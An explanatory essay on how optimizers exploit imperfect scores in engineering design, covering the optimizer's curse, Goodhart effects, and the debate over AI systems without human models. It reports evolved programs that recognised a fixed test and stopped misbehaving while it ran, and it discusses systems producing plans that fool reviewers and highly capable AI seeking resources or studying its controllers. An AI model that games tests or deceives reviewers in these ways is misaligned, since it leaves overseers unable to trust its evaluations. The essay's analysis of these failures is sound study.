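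Wang and Huang build on a 1991 economics result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort towards tasks an employer can measure. Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof assumes that effort spent on one quality never improves another. Engineers can sometimes find a change that improves two qualities at once.

### Selection on error

A search can also produce a disappointing design when the score omits nothing. Suppose each design has a true value $V$ and a score $S=V+E$, where $E$ is an error. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

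Their variances add, so $S$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The best of 1,000 designs therefore has an average score of

$$3.24\times\sqrt2\approx 4.6 .$$

To find what that design is really worth, suppose that we know its score is $s$. Nothing in the set-up distinguishes $V$ from $E$, so their expected values must be equal, and they have to add up to $s$. Hence

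$$\mathbb E[V\mid S=s]=\frac s2,$$

and the winner is worth about 2.3 on average. The other 2.3 is error. With unequal variances, the share of the score that is genuine becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(E)},$$

a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses for AI models trained on an imperfect score.

The errors in this example are unbiased, averaging zero over all the designs, but the winner's error averages 2.3 because a design with an unlucky error rarely wins. This effect is usually called the optimizer's curse, after the title of Smith and Winkler (2006). It appears even with a few options. If three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard normal error, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures but confirmed that the winner's average overestimate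 shrinks as the true values lie further apart. A project that is far better than the rest will win whatever its error is, so winning doesn't suggest that its error was lucky.

More search raises both halves of the winning score. Among a million designs, the best score averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. The gap between score and true value grows from 2.3 to 3.4 because the search selects for a high sum without separating the genuine part from the rest. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the same fixed proportion, with a gain that grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ designs, but its conclusion that stronger optimization does not help is too strong. In its model, the genuine improvement also keeps growing, only more slowly than the score.

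An engineer can correct the prediction with Bayesian statistics, which pull each score towards the average by an amount that depends on its reliability. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year used this kind of analysis. In the example above, the correction halves every score without changing the ranking, so the engineer builds the same design but expects less of it.

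The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a conventional design scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and a strange one scores 5 with an error variance of 4. The corrected values are $4\times\frac12=2$ and $5\times\frac15=1$, so the conventional design is the better choice. But to make this correction, the engineer has to know that the simulator is less reliable for strange designs.

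### When more search makes the design worse

With independent normal errors, more search always helps on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens without independence. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If true value and error are both normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected true value of designs that score above a high threshold $m$ is roughly

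$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m .$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a>b$, meaning that true values vary more than errors. The fraction is then always positive, and they call this case benign. But if errors vary more than true values and mostly favour bad designs, the fraction can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, it is $-\tfrac14$, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of score.

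The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose that the errors are normal and independent as before, except that one design in a thousand, good or bad, triggers a bug that replaces its score with 100. The average true value of the winner is then:

| Designs tried | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

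A search through 10 designs almost never hits the bug, but a search through 10,000 almost always does, and it then returns a design no better than one picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure extremal and describes it as harder to anticipate than ordinary selection on error, because it may not appear until the optimization is strong.

Large errors can occur without a bug. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and true value can be negatively correlated among the top designs if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a similar progression for several distributions, with optimization going from useful to useless to harmful. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly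 in low-value designs, and the expected true value of the top-scoring design falls towards the minimum rather than the average.

### Which mechanism explains which design

A trade-off explains Drela's bumpy airfoils well, since they perform better at the scored lift coefficients but worse at unscored ones. Trade-offs also explain many of the shapes that nobody can machine or empty of powder, because openings reduce stiffness. A least-weight truss lacks spare bars for the same reason, since they would add weight. The simulator can be perfectly accurate in all of these cases, so better physics would not help.

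Selection on error accounts for Feldt's overflowing braking force, Punch's overlapping carbon atoms, the checkerboards in topology optimization, and Layzell's radios, which picked up outside signals that the measuring device registered as oscillation. These errors were small or absent for ordinary designs and enormous for a few unusual ones, so the table with the bug models them better than the calculation with normal errors.

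The optimizer chose almost the right width for the square tube that buckles in two ways. Its main error was overestimating the tube's strength, as in ordinary selection on error, although the example looks like a trade-off between strength and tolerance of imperfections.

Some cases belong to both groups, because an omitted requirement is also an error in the score. In the bracket example, the score is $\sqrt x$ and the true value is $\sqrt x+\sqrt y$, so the error is $-\sqrt y$, which favours the designs that are hardest to inspect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses one term, proxy error, for both omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones. The distinction is still useful in a workshop. Measuring the winning design again by an independent method exposes a lucky error, but it doesn't reveal that nobody can inspect the bracket, because the second test also measures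 only stiffness.

The most likely explanation for the 20-metre lens is that its size hardly affected the score, so nothing steered the search away from thick glass. Neither mechanism described above explains the lens well. The thickness was probably not needed for sharpness, since the earlier search with a size limit did about as well, and the simulator had no known error that favoured the lens.

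The NOT gate that needed an oscilloscope probably arose in the same way. Nothing suggests that relying on the instrument improved the score, but the score didn't penalize it either. The small waves on Drela's airfoils and the redundant turns in the ST5 construction programs remained for the same reason. Thompson's tone discriminator is a less clear case, since a circuit that also tolerated heat and cold might have been harder to evolve.

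When there are many unstated requirements, most high-scoring designs may violate at least one, even if each requirement is usually met. Suppose there are ten, none affects the score, and 80% of the high-scoring designs meet any given one. If the requirements are independent, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of those designs meet all ten.

Neither mechanism applies to the redesign of the ST5 antenna for its lower orbit, because that requirement was new.

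### When leaving out a requirement does no harm

An incomplete score can still rank the available designs correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed scores on AI agents and found that some caused no harm. In a traffic simulation, agents still got good results when the score penalised acceleration too lightly, but not when it penalised lane changes too lightly.

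A small flaw in a score can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score wrongly rewards an intermediate state on the way to the goal, giving it a twentieth of the goal's reward. Reaching the goal means a long wait before the next reward, so an agent that maximises its average score stays in the intermediate state indefinitely.

Leaving a requirement out of the score is harmless if the highest-scoring designs also tend to meet it. For example, the gate that Stoica and colleagues evolved at one temperature also worked at −20 and 200 °C. But a correlation between score and requirement among typical designs may not hold among the best ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in some reference group does not establish that maximizing one quantity maximizes the other. If a group of brackets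 differ mainly in how much of the budget they waste, the stiffer ones will also be easier to inspect. The search soon reaches designs that waste none of the budget, and after that, making a bracket stiffer makes it harder to inspect.

A requirement can also be safely omitted from the score if the design space excludes the bad values. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimization pushes an omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, which does little harm if that value is acceptable. If every bracket the program can describe has $y\ge4$, a search for stiffness ends at $x=6$ and $y=4$, with a true value of 4.45 instead of 4.47. The four identical arms of the first ST5 antennas similarly limited how uneven the signal could be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain,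 but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep these attributes fixed when nobody has a list of them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about excluding bad outcomes in advance. They study very capable AI agents that people judge only by results. The designers of such an agent need to supply at least $D/p$ bits of information about what they want. Here $D$ grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome, and $p$ is the greatest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. Dividing by $p$ allows for the many safe outcomes that will turn out to be unattainable. If $p$ is one in a million, the designers need to supply at least a million times $D$ bits.

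The proof treats outcomes, or at best clusters of similar outcomes, as unrelated, so learning about one reveals nothing about the next. In lens design, though, outcomes are related. Anyone who knows that a 20-metre lens is useless also knows that a 21-metre one is, and a single limit in millimetres excludes both. Marklund and colleagues themselves describe most known examples of such failures as benign and usually correctable.

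A written constraint can protect an unwritten requirement by stopping the search before it violates that requirement. For example, a constraint that keeps room for a milling cutter may stop the search before the design becomes too hard to inspect. This only works if the constraint limits the right quantity. If it only caps the stiffness at $x=6$, the search can leave the other four units of budget unused, because spending them on inspection doesn't raise the score.

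Finally, the search can stop once it reaches a target, as it did for the ST5 antenna. If the bracket search starts at $x=1$ and stops as soon as $\sqrt x$ reaches 2.5, it has used 6.25 units on stiffness, and 3.75 can remain for inspection. The true value is then 4.44. This works only if the target is a threshold. If the score keeps rising as the design gets closer to an exact value, the search is still maximising, and it may sacrifice other requirements for a tiny improvement in the score.

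Marklund and colleagues prove a general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that supports stopping early. They penalise the optimizer for departing from a harmless default policy and show that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a score that contains very little information can improve on the default if the penalty is strong enough. In the table with the bug, the true value similarly peaks at around 100 designs. But an engineer with only the scores would not see this peak, because the scores keep rising after the true value starts to fall.

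Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the score during the search instead. At each stage, the score should contain the attributes that currently offer the most true value for the resources they use. If the optimizer wastes no resources and takes small enough steps, every increase in the score then also increases true value. For the bracket, the score would reward stiffness up to $x=5$, where an extra unit of stiffness and an extra unit of inspection are worth the same. Someone has to know what both are worth to recognise that point.

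## Who supplies the missing requirements

In most of the cases so far, somebody looked at a finished design, objected to it and changed the search. This depends on the right person looking at the right time. Missing requirements can also come from people choosing among many good designs, software that learns from designs earlier engineers accepted, or a language model that guesses what a client left out. These methods catch different omissions and need very different amounts of information about people.

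### Rock layers that no geologist would accept

Oil prospectors set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes from boundaries between layers of rock. To locate those boundaries, they need to know how fast sound travels at every point underground. Marc Schoenauer, a French computer scientist, and his colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find these speeds. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) describes the work, and Schoenauer and Sebag discuss it again in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*.

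Each candidate was a list of points, each with a speed, and every place underground took the speed of the nearest point. To combine two parents, the program drew a random line across both and swapped the points on one side.

The geologists on the project preferred a score called semblance. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at depth $z$ under rock with speed $v$, and that a receiver stands at a distance $h$ from the explosion. Anyone who assumes a speed of $v'$ will calculate from the echo's arrival time that the boundary is at a depth of

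$$z'=\sqrt{\left(\frac{v'}{v}\right)^2\left(z^2+\frac{h^2}{4}\right)-\frac{h^2}{4}} .$$

If the assumed speed is correct, every receiver gives the same depth. If it is 10% too high, a boundary at 1,000 metres appears at 1,100 metres directly below the explosion and at about 1,190 metres from a receiver two kilometres away. Semblance measures how well the receivers agree. It takes about a tenth of the computing time of the usual alternative, which is to simulate the sound waves for each candidate and compare the result with the recordings.

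The team tested the search on recordings it had simulated from an invented piece of ground, so it knew the correct answer. The search found layouts that scored better than the correct answer, including some with very slow rock between two layers of very fast rock. Lehman and colleagues quote an expert who wrote that these layouts "cannot be thought as a solution by anyone having even the smallest experience" with seismic data.

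A textbook approximation suggests why such a sandwich can do well. For receivers fairly close to the explosion, the agreement between depths depends on the layers above a boundary only through an average speed,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i v_i^2\,t_i}{\sum_i t_i}},$$

where $t_i$ is the time that sound spends in layer $i$. Three layers with speeds of 3,500, 1,580 and 3,500 metres per second and equal travel times have the same $V$ as uniform rock at 3,000. The sandwich would put the boundary about 5% too high, but the receivers would agree almost perfectly, and semblance measures only their agreement.

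The expert's objection did not lead to a new constraint. Schoenauer and Sebag list rules that any specialist knows, for example that neighbouring blocks do not differ enormously in speed and that deep rock is not slow, but they call such rules very difficult to include. The program already had all the speeds needed to check them, but real ground sometimes breaks the rules. Salt carries sound much faster than the sediment that can lie beneath it, so a strict limit might exclude the correct map.

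The team instead alternated between the two scores, using semblance for 5 to 10 generations and then the full wave simulation for 2 to 5, which eliminated the strange layouts. This makes sense if the layouts resembled the sandwich above, because each jump between 3,500 and 1,580 metres per second would reflect about 38% of the wave's amplitude and produce strong echoes that the recordings did not contain. After 200 hours on a workstation of the time, the combined search reached an average error of about 12% on part of the test ground, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area.

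The expert noticed the problem, and adding more physics fixed it. In this test, a program could also have noticed it by checking whether any layout scored higher than the known true one, which would prove that the score was wrong. But prospectors do not know the truth about real ground, so a specialist's reaction may be their only warning.

Schoenauer and Sebag also describe a case in which expert knowledge could be written as a rule. Their program searched for a formula relating the force on a hard point to the distance it had sunk into a material. A physicist would never add metres to seconds, so Sebag and Alain Ratle gave the program a grammar that could only produce formulas with consistent units. For formulas up to a certain size, this cut the number of possibilities from about $3.5\times10^{23}$ to $10^{14}$. On average, the results were six standard deviations better than those without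 the grammar. The rule contains no information about people. It also has no exceptions, which is probably why it was easier to write than the rules about rock.

### A bracket for a balloon telescope

Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, designs spacecraft parts with commercial generative design software, which builds on topology optimization and returns several finished shapes. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) compares people and software at designing a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that hangs from a balloon.

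The bracket had six written requirements. It had to fit the bolt holes on the telescope and those on the assembly it carried, and stay out of the way of that assembly and its light paths. It also had to survive the shock of a parachute opening, have no natural frequency below 100 Hz (to avoid resonating with a cooler) and weigh about 0.2 kg. A designer and a structural analyst worked on it for two days. Their first version was too heavy, so they cut pockets into it and then adjusted the pockets. Their fourth version was a completely different design that met the requirements but was hard to mill or 3D print.

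One engineer spent about half an hour setting up the software by marking the surfaces to keep and the spaces to avoid, entering the loads, and selecting milling or printing. About an hour later, the program had produced a design for each process. The milled design had a lowest natural frequency of 740 Hz per kilogram of bracket, and the printed design had 885. Among the human designs that a workshop could have made with minor changes, the best had 240.

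This reverses the usual story, since the experts produced the design that met every written requirement but was hard to make. The six requirements do not mention manufacturing, which the designers checked afterwards by uploading their models to machining companies' websites. The software had it as a constraint throughout. The comparison therefore shows the value of writing the requirement down early at least as much as the quality of the optimizer. It also covers only one bracket and comes from the engineer who developed the process, although he reports similar gains in 20 other applications.

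McClelland's process still relies on people to notice requirements the software hasn't been given. NASA explains in an article about his work that the designer may have to block out a path for a laser beam or leave room for technicians' hands during assembly. McClelland says in the article that the "algorithms do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. Slides NASA released in 2023 describe the development of typical metal structures as "now automated", but this is accurate only for the steps after someone has specified the requirements.

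Room for the technician's hand is a human requirement, but the software represents it as an empty space of a certain size and uses no information about what technicians like or how they think. Once someone has worked out how much room a hand needs, other engineers can reuse the figure. McClelland also encodes standing rules, such as how far a bolt must be from an edge and how much clearance a tool needs. Reusable requirements matter at NASA, which he says makes thousands of one-off parts every year. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) lists the Dragonfly mission to Saturn's moon Titan and Mars Sample Return among the planned users.

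Expert inspection also has limits. The simulation predicted that the printed versions of the EXCITE bracket would be stronger than the milled one, but in load tests the milled one was stronger. McClelland suspects that the manufacturers' figures for the printing materials were less accurate, which nobody could have seen by looking at the shape.

Repairing the score after each objection can also take several attempts. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung their foot into the air. They scored almost ten times better than the real jumpers, which looked like a breakthrough until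 Krcah watched them move.

### Choosing among many good designs

An engineer who cannot list every requirement in advance may still recognise a suitable design. Kononova, Shir and colleagues (2021) argue in *Addressing the Multiplicity of Solutions in Optical Lens Design* for searches that return as many good lenses as possible, because cost, ease of manufacture and other factors that may decide the final choice are often unknown when the search begins.

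They tested this on the Cooke triplet, a classic three-element lens design. The program could vary the curvature of the six surfaces but not the thicknesses, gaps or types of glass. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to converge on one design, so they used niching, which divides the population into groups and keeps them apart. The program maintained 20 groups, each around its own best lens, and then improved the results with damped least squares. An earlier analysis had identified 21 locally optimal triplets. The search found 19 of them in one run and all 21 at least once in five runs. Across the whole project, it found 540 new triplets, some with better scores than the known designs.

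The 540 new lenses are less varied than you might expect from so many, because they resemble the 21 known ones in shape. The score also hardly changes in most directions around the known designs, so many of the new ones may lie along the same few valleys. That could be useful, since a designer can move along a valley to a cheaper lens and lose almost no sharpness. A bigger problem is that Kononova and colleagues decided how far apart to keep the groups by using the distances between the known designs, which someone working on a new kind of lens would not have.

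If ten unstated requirements each rule out a fifth of the high-scoring designs, as in the previous section, a search that returns 20 independent designs has a 90% chance of including at least one that meets all ten. If each requirement rules out half, the chance falls to 2%. The designs also have to be substantially different from one another. Choosing among the results of Gagné's five runs would not have helped, because all five designs belonged to the same family.

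Offering the engineer more designs also helps little if a requirement conflicts with the score. One example is the bracket that divides ten units between stiffness $x$ and ease of inspection $y$, with a score of $\sqrt x$. A search that returned every design within 5% of the best score would include none with more than one unit of ease of inspection. To include the even split, which is the best bracket, the search would have to accept scores 29% below the maximum. The engineer therefore has to know how much performance to give up before seeing the designs that this would add.

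Choosing takes time as well. A later search for a six-element camera lens returned about 14,500 candidates on average, in roughly an hour. A designer who spent one minute on each would need six working weeks. The program sorted them into 636 types by the direction of each curve and the kind of glass, and a designer could look at one of each type in less than two days. But how the program defines a type determines which differences the designer sees.

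In interactive evolution, people choose during the search instead of at the end. The program shows a person a small group of designs, the person picks the most promising, and the program breeds the next group from those. Karl Sims, who also evolved the swimming creatures, bred abstract pictures this way in the early 1990s. The method suits qualities such as beauty that nobody can express as a formula, and it needs no model of the viewer because the viewer judges the designs directly. But people tire quickly. Gagné's lens search scored 437,500 offspring, and a person judging one every five seconds would need 15 working weeks.

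People can also judge only what they perceive. A viewer looking at pictures of Layzell's NOT gate would not have noticed that it needed the oscilloscope. Over many rounds of choosing, the viewer's approval becomes the score, so if some designs look better than they are, the search will select for them, just as it selects for designs that exploit a simulator's errors.

### Learning from existing designs

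Kononova and colleagues note that experienced lens designers often start from a known design and add or remove elements whose function they understand. The new lens tends to meet unwritten requirements because the makers of the original had to buy the glass, mount it and sell the finished lens.

Software can use existing designs in a similar way. A statistical model trained on a catalogue learns how probable a design $x$ is among those that people have built. The search then maximises

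$$S(x)+\lambda\log p(x),$$

where $S$ is the score, $p$ is the probability and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise unusual designs. This resembles the penalty for departing from a harmless default that Marklund and colleagues studied, with the catalogue as the default.

Suppose glass elements in a catalogue are typically 1 cm thick, and one standard deviation is a factor of two in either direction. Gagné's 20.3-metre element is then 11 standard deviations from normal, so almost any penalty would exclude it without anyone having to think of a size limit. But the best human entry in the same contest had an element 23 cm thick, which is 4.5 standard deviations from normal. Only about one element in 300,000 in the catalogue would be thicker, so the program would probably have excluded the human entry's element too, even though the rules allowed it.

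A catalogue shows what engineers chose but not why. A shape may be missing because it cracks, because the tools to make it didn't exist, or because nobody thought of it. The evolved ST5 antennas looked nothing like the helix engineers would normally have used, so a strong preference for familiar shapes could have kept the search from finding them. Catalogues also leave out rejected designs, which would be the best evidence of what engineers object to. They don't reflect new requirements either, such as ST5's need for a signal straight up after the change of orbit.

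This method represents people indirectly, because the catalogue reflects their budgets, habits and tastes as well as the laws of physics. The software cannot easily separate these influences. A network trained only on simulated examples, like the one the Princeton group uses for radio chips, learns about physics but not about people. Researchers in AI safety have proposed deliberately using such traces of human preferences. For example, if a robot enters a room where someone has carefully walked around a vase for years, the unbroken vase is evidence that people want to keep it intact.

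### Asking a language model

A large language model is trained on far more engineering text than any catalogue contains, including textbooks, standards and complaints from machinists. If a client asks for a light, stiff bracket, the model can suggest that someone will need to get a spanner to the bolts. Holmes reports in *Text-to-spaceship* that Goddard's engineers are already extending their generative design work to "text-to-structure workflows", which start from a written description.

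A language model is most likely to help with requirements that are common knowledge and written down somewhere, such as leaving room for a technician's hand. It has less information about requirements that concern one workshop's clamps, or about the judgement of lens shapes that Thibault and colleagues attribute to a designer's personal feeling. It also can't account for a client's change to the orbit unless someone supplies that information.

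A model can also add requirements that the client doesn't want. If it had assumed that a lens should fit in a camera, it would have ruled out the best human entry in the 1990 lens contest. An engineer must notice an unnecessary limit before deleting it, and that is harder than noticing a missing limit when the result is a 20-metre lens.

A test of this ability has to differ from an ordinary design test. If a simulator grades the model's bracket only for strength and weight, a bracket that nobody can assemble may get full marks, because the grade leaves out the same requirements as the brief. A more informative test would delete one requirement from each of a set of real briefs and count how often the model restores it. The test should also count the requirements the model adds that the client would reject, since a model could otherwise score well by listing as many requirements as possible.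 Practising engineers should take the same test because they also miss things, as the fourth version of the EXCITE bracket showed.

This method requires a fuller representation of people than the others do. To infer what a client forgot to mention, the model has to represent what clients usually want, what they consider too obvious to say, and perhaps what they will approve. Some AI-safety researchers see that as a reason for caution.

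### The case for systems without human models

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for more work on AI systems that contain no human models. They define a human model as a representation of what people say they want, approve of or do, as distinct from what people would actually want on reflection. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, but their main example is an engineering task.

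Suppose such a system designs a public transport network for a new city. Its designers first test it on invented cities, and it produces good-looking plans with persuasive arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say this is better evidence if the system knows nothing about people, because a system that knows what people approve of may have produced a plan that suits the reviewers rather than the passengers. They compare the test to an exam, which measures knowledge less well when students have practised on past papers instead of studying the subject.

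As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. About 90% of the approved plans are then good. If the system learns what reviewers like and gets them to approve 80% of its bad plans, only 54% of the approved plans are good. But knowing about people might also improve the plans. If it raises the share of good plans from 50% to 90%, then 91% of approved plans are good, even though reviewers still approve 80% of the bad ones. The case for leaving out human models therefore depends on both how much they improve the plans and how much they weaken the review.

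Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving human models out of a system doesn't make a review of its plans fully independent. If reviewers reject a plan and the designers adjust the system until the reviewers are satisfied, the process favours plans that fool reviewers. They expect this effect to be weaker than it would be with a human model in the system, because it acts once per revision instead of throughout the search.

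Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how strong the effect can be when a test is part of the search. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying while it lasted. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the work that speeds up copying, so some passed by luck. Selection against a fixed test was enough to produce evasion, even though the programs had no model of Ofria or anyone else.

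Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. A sign error in a lens program would produce a very blurry lens, but in a system that contains an accurate model of human preferences, the same error may make the system optimize for exactly what people hate. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2019, during the training of a language model on human ratings. A coding error reversed the ratings overnight, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that the raters had marked lowest.

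They acknowledge that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and they do not see how to automatically turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling people. They also acknowledge that human models may be the best way to get good performance. They call their arguments tentative and recommend deciding early whether to model people, because a system that does so should do it very well.

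### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI-safety researcher, agreed with much of the reasoning but not the conclusion. He pictured a huge range of possible behaviours, from which people have to select the one they want. Each bit of information about what they want halves the range. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system with that much information about human wishes has a model of people, whether or not anyone intended it. A system without such a model will be less useful, so it will lose to competitors unless its developers are far ahead or everyone agrees to hold back.

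The grammar that required consistent units reduced the number of formulas by a factor of about three billion, or 32 bits if all the formulas were equally likely at the start. A person who picks one of 16 designs supplies at most 4 bits, so it would take at least eight such choices to provide as much information. A physical rule can therefore narrow a search efficiently, but it gives no information about human preferences. Shah's point applies to the remaining information, for which there may be no such rule.

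In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. He supported steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering, which needs little modelling of people, and away from sales and marketing. He gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that does scientific work without modelling people. But he would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from them is much easier than rediscovering how to reason.

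Shah changed his mind on one point. He had not fully appreciated that supervising how a system reasons, rather than only checking its results, gives it much more information about people. He guessed that this might give a physics system ten times as much, though he said he had made the number up. He thought it would make almost no difference for a marketing system, because the task already contains so much information about people.

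Garrabrant's reasons had changed too, and he now cared most about whether an overseer could check what a system was thinking about. It should be easier to confirm that a system isn't thinking about people at all than that it is thinking about them without planning to manipulate them. Shah accepted that not thinking about people makes a physics system safer while it is only somewhat more capable than they are. He worried more about much more capable systems, which might seek resources, start studying the humans who control them and learn quickly.

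Even a physical task can contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. The EXCITE brief specifies quarter-inch bolts with 20 threads to the inch, which suggests an American workshop. Feldt's aircraft controller had to keep the deceleration below 2.8 g for the pilot's sake, so its score contained a fact about the human body. These details fall far short of a psychological model that a system could use to deceive someone. A system that read thousands of complete project files, with emails and reviewers' comments, would learn much more about people.

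### What engineering experience adds to the debate

Engineering gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about reviews. The searches in this field had no information about their reviewers and were not optimized to look convincing, so many of their failures were obvious. Someone who knew the subject could reject a lens as long as a large bus, atoms piled at a single point or impossible layers of rock at a glance. A search trained to win specialists' approval might have found a layout with the same high semblance that looked like ordinary geology.

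Other failures also arose without human influence but were hard to see, such as the imaging lens's sensitivity to workshop errors and the NOT gate's reliance on an oscilloscope. Reviewers can also reject a good design, as Krenn nearly did with the entanglement experiment, which turned out to be correct. Reviewers' approval is more trustworthy when the system has no information about them, but reviewers still need the right tests.

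Shah's side can point out that none of these searches found a missing requirement by itself. People supplied the room for hands, the way out for the powder and the minimum length of a detector's cavity. They could do this because they knew what each design was for.

However, the requirements they supplied were usually short and physical: a length, an angle, a volume to keep empty or another simulation to run. The software could use them without any information about why they mattered. This suggests dividing the work. A person or a language model could propose the constraints, an engineer could review them, and a search with no information about people could then look for the best design. Checking a list of limits in millimetres and newtons is much easier than checking the reasoning of a system that models its client. But the engineer might overlook what is missing from the list, just as the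 original client did.

The published cases probably also make missing requirements look easier to write down than they are. Researchers have good reason to report a flaw they noticed and fixed with one line of code. Flaws that nobody noticed went unreported, and a team that could not express its objection may have abandoned the method, as the physicists who worked with Punch did. All of these searches were also narrow programs that could change only a small set of things. The cases are reasonable evidence that a bracket optimizer can work without a model of people, but much weaker evidence about a system that chooses its own projects, negotiates with suppliers or plans a city's transport.
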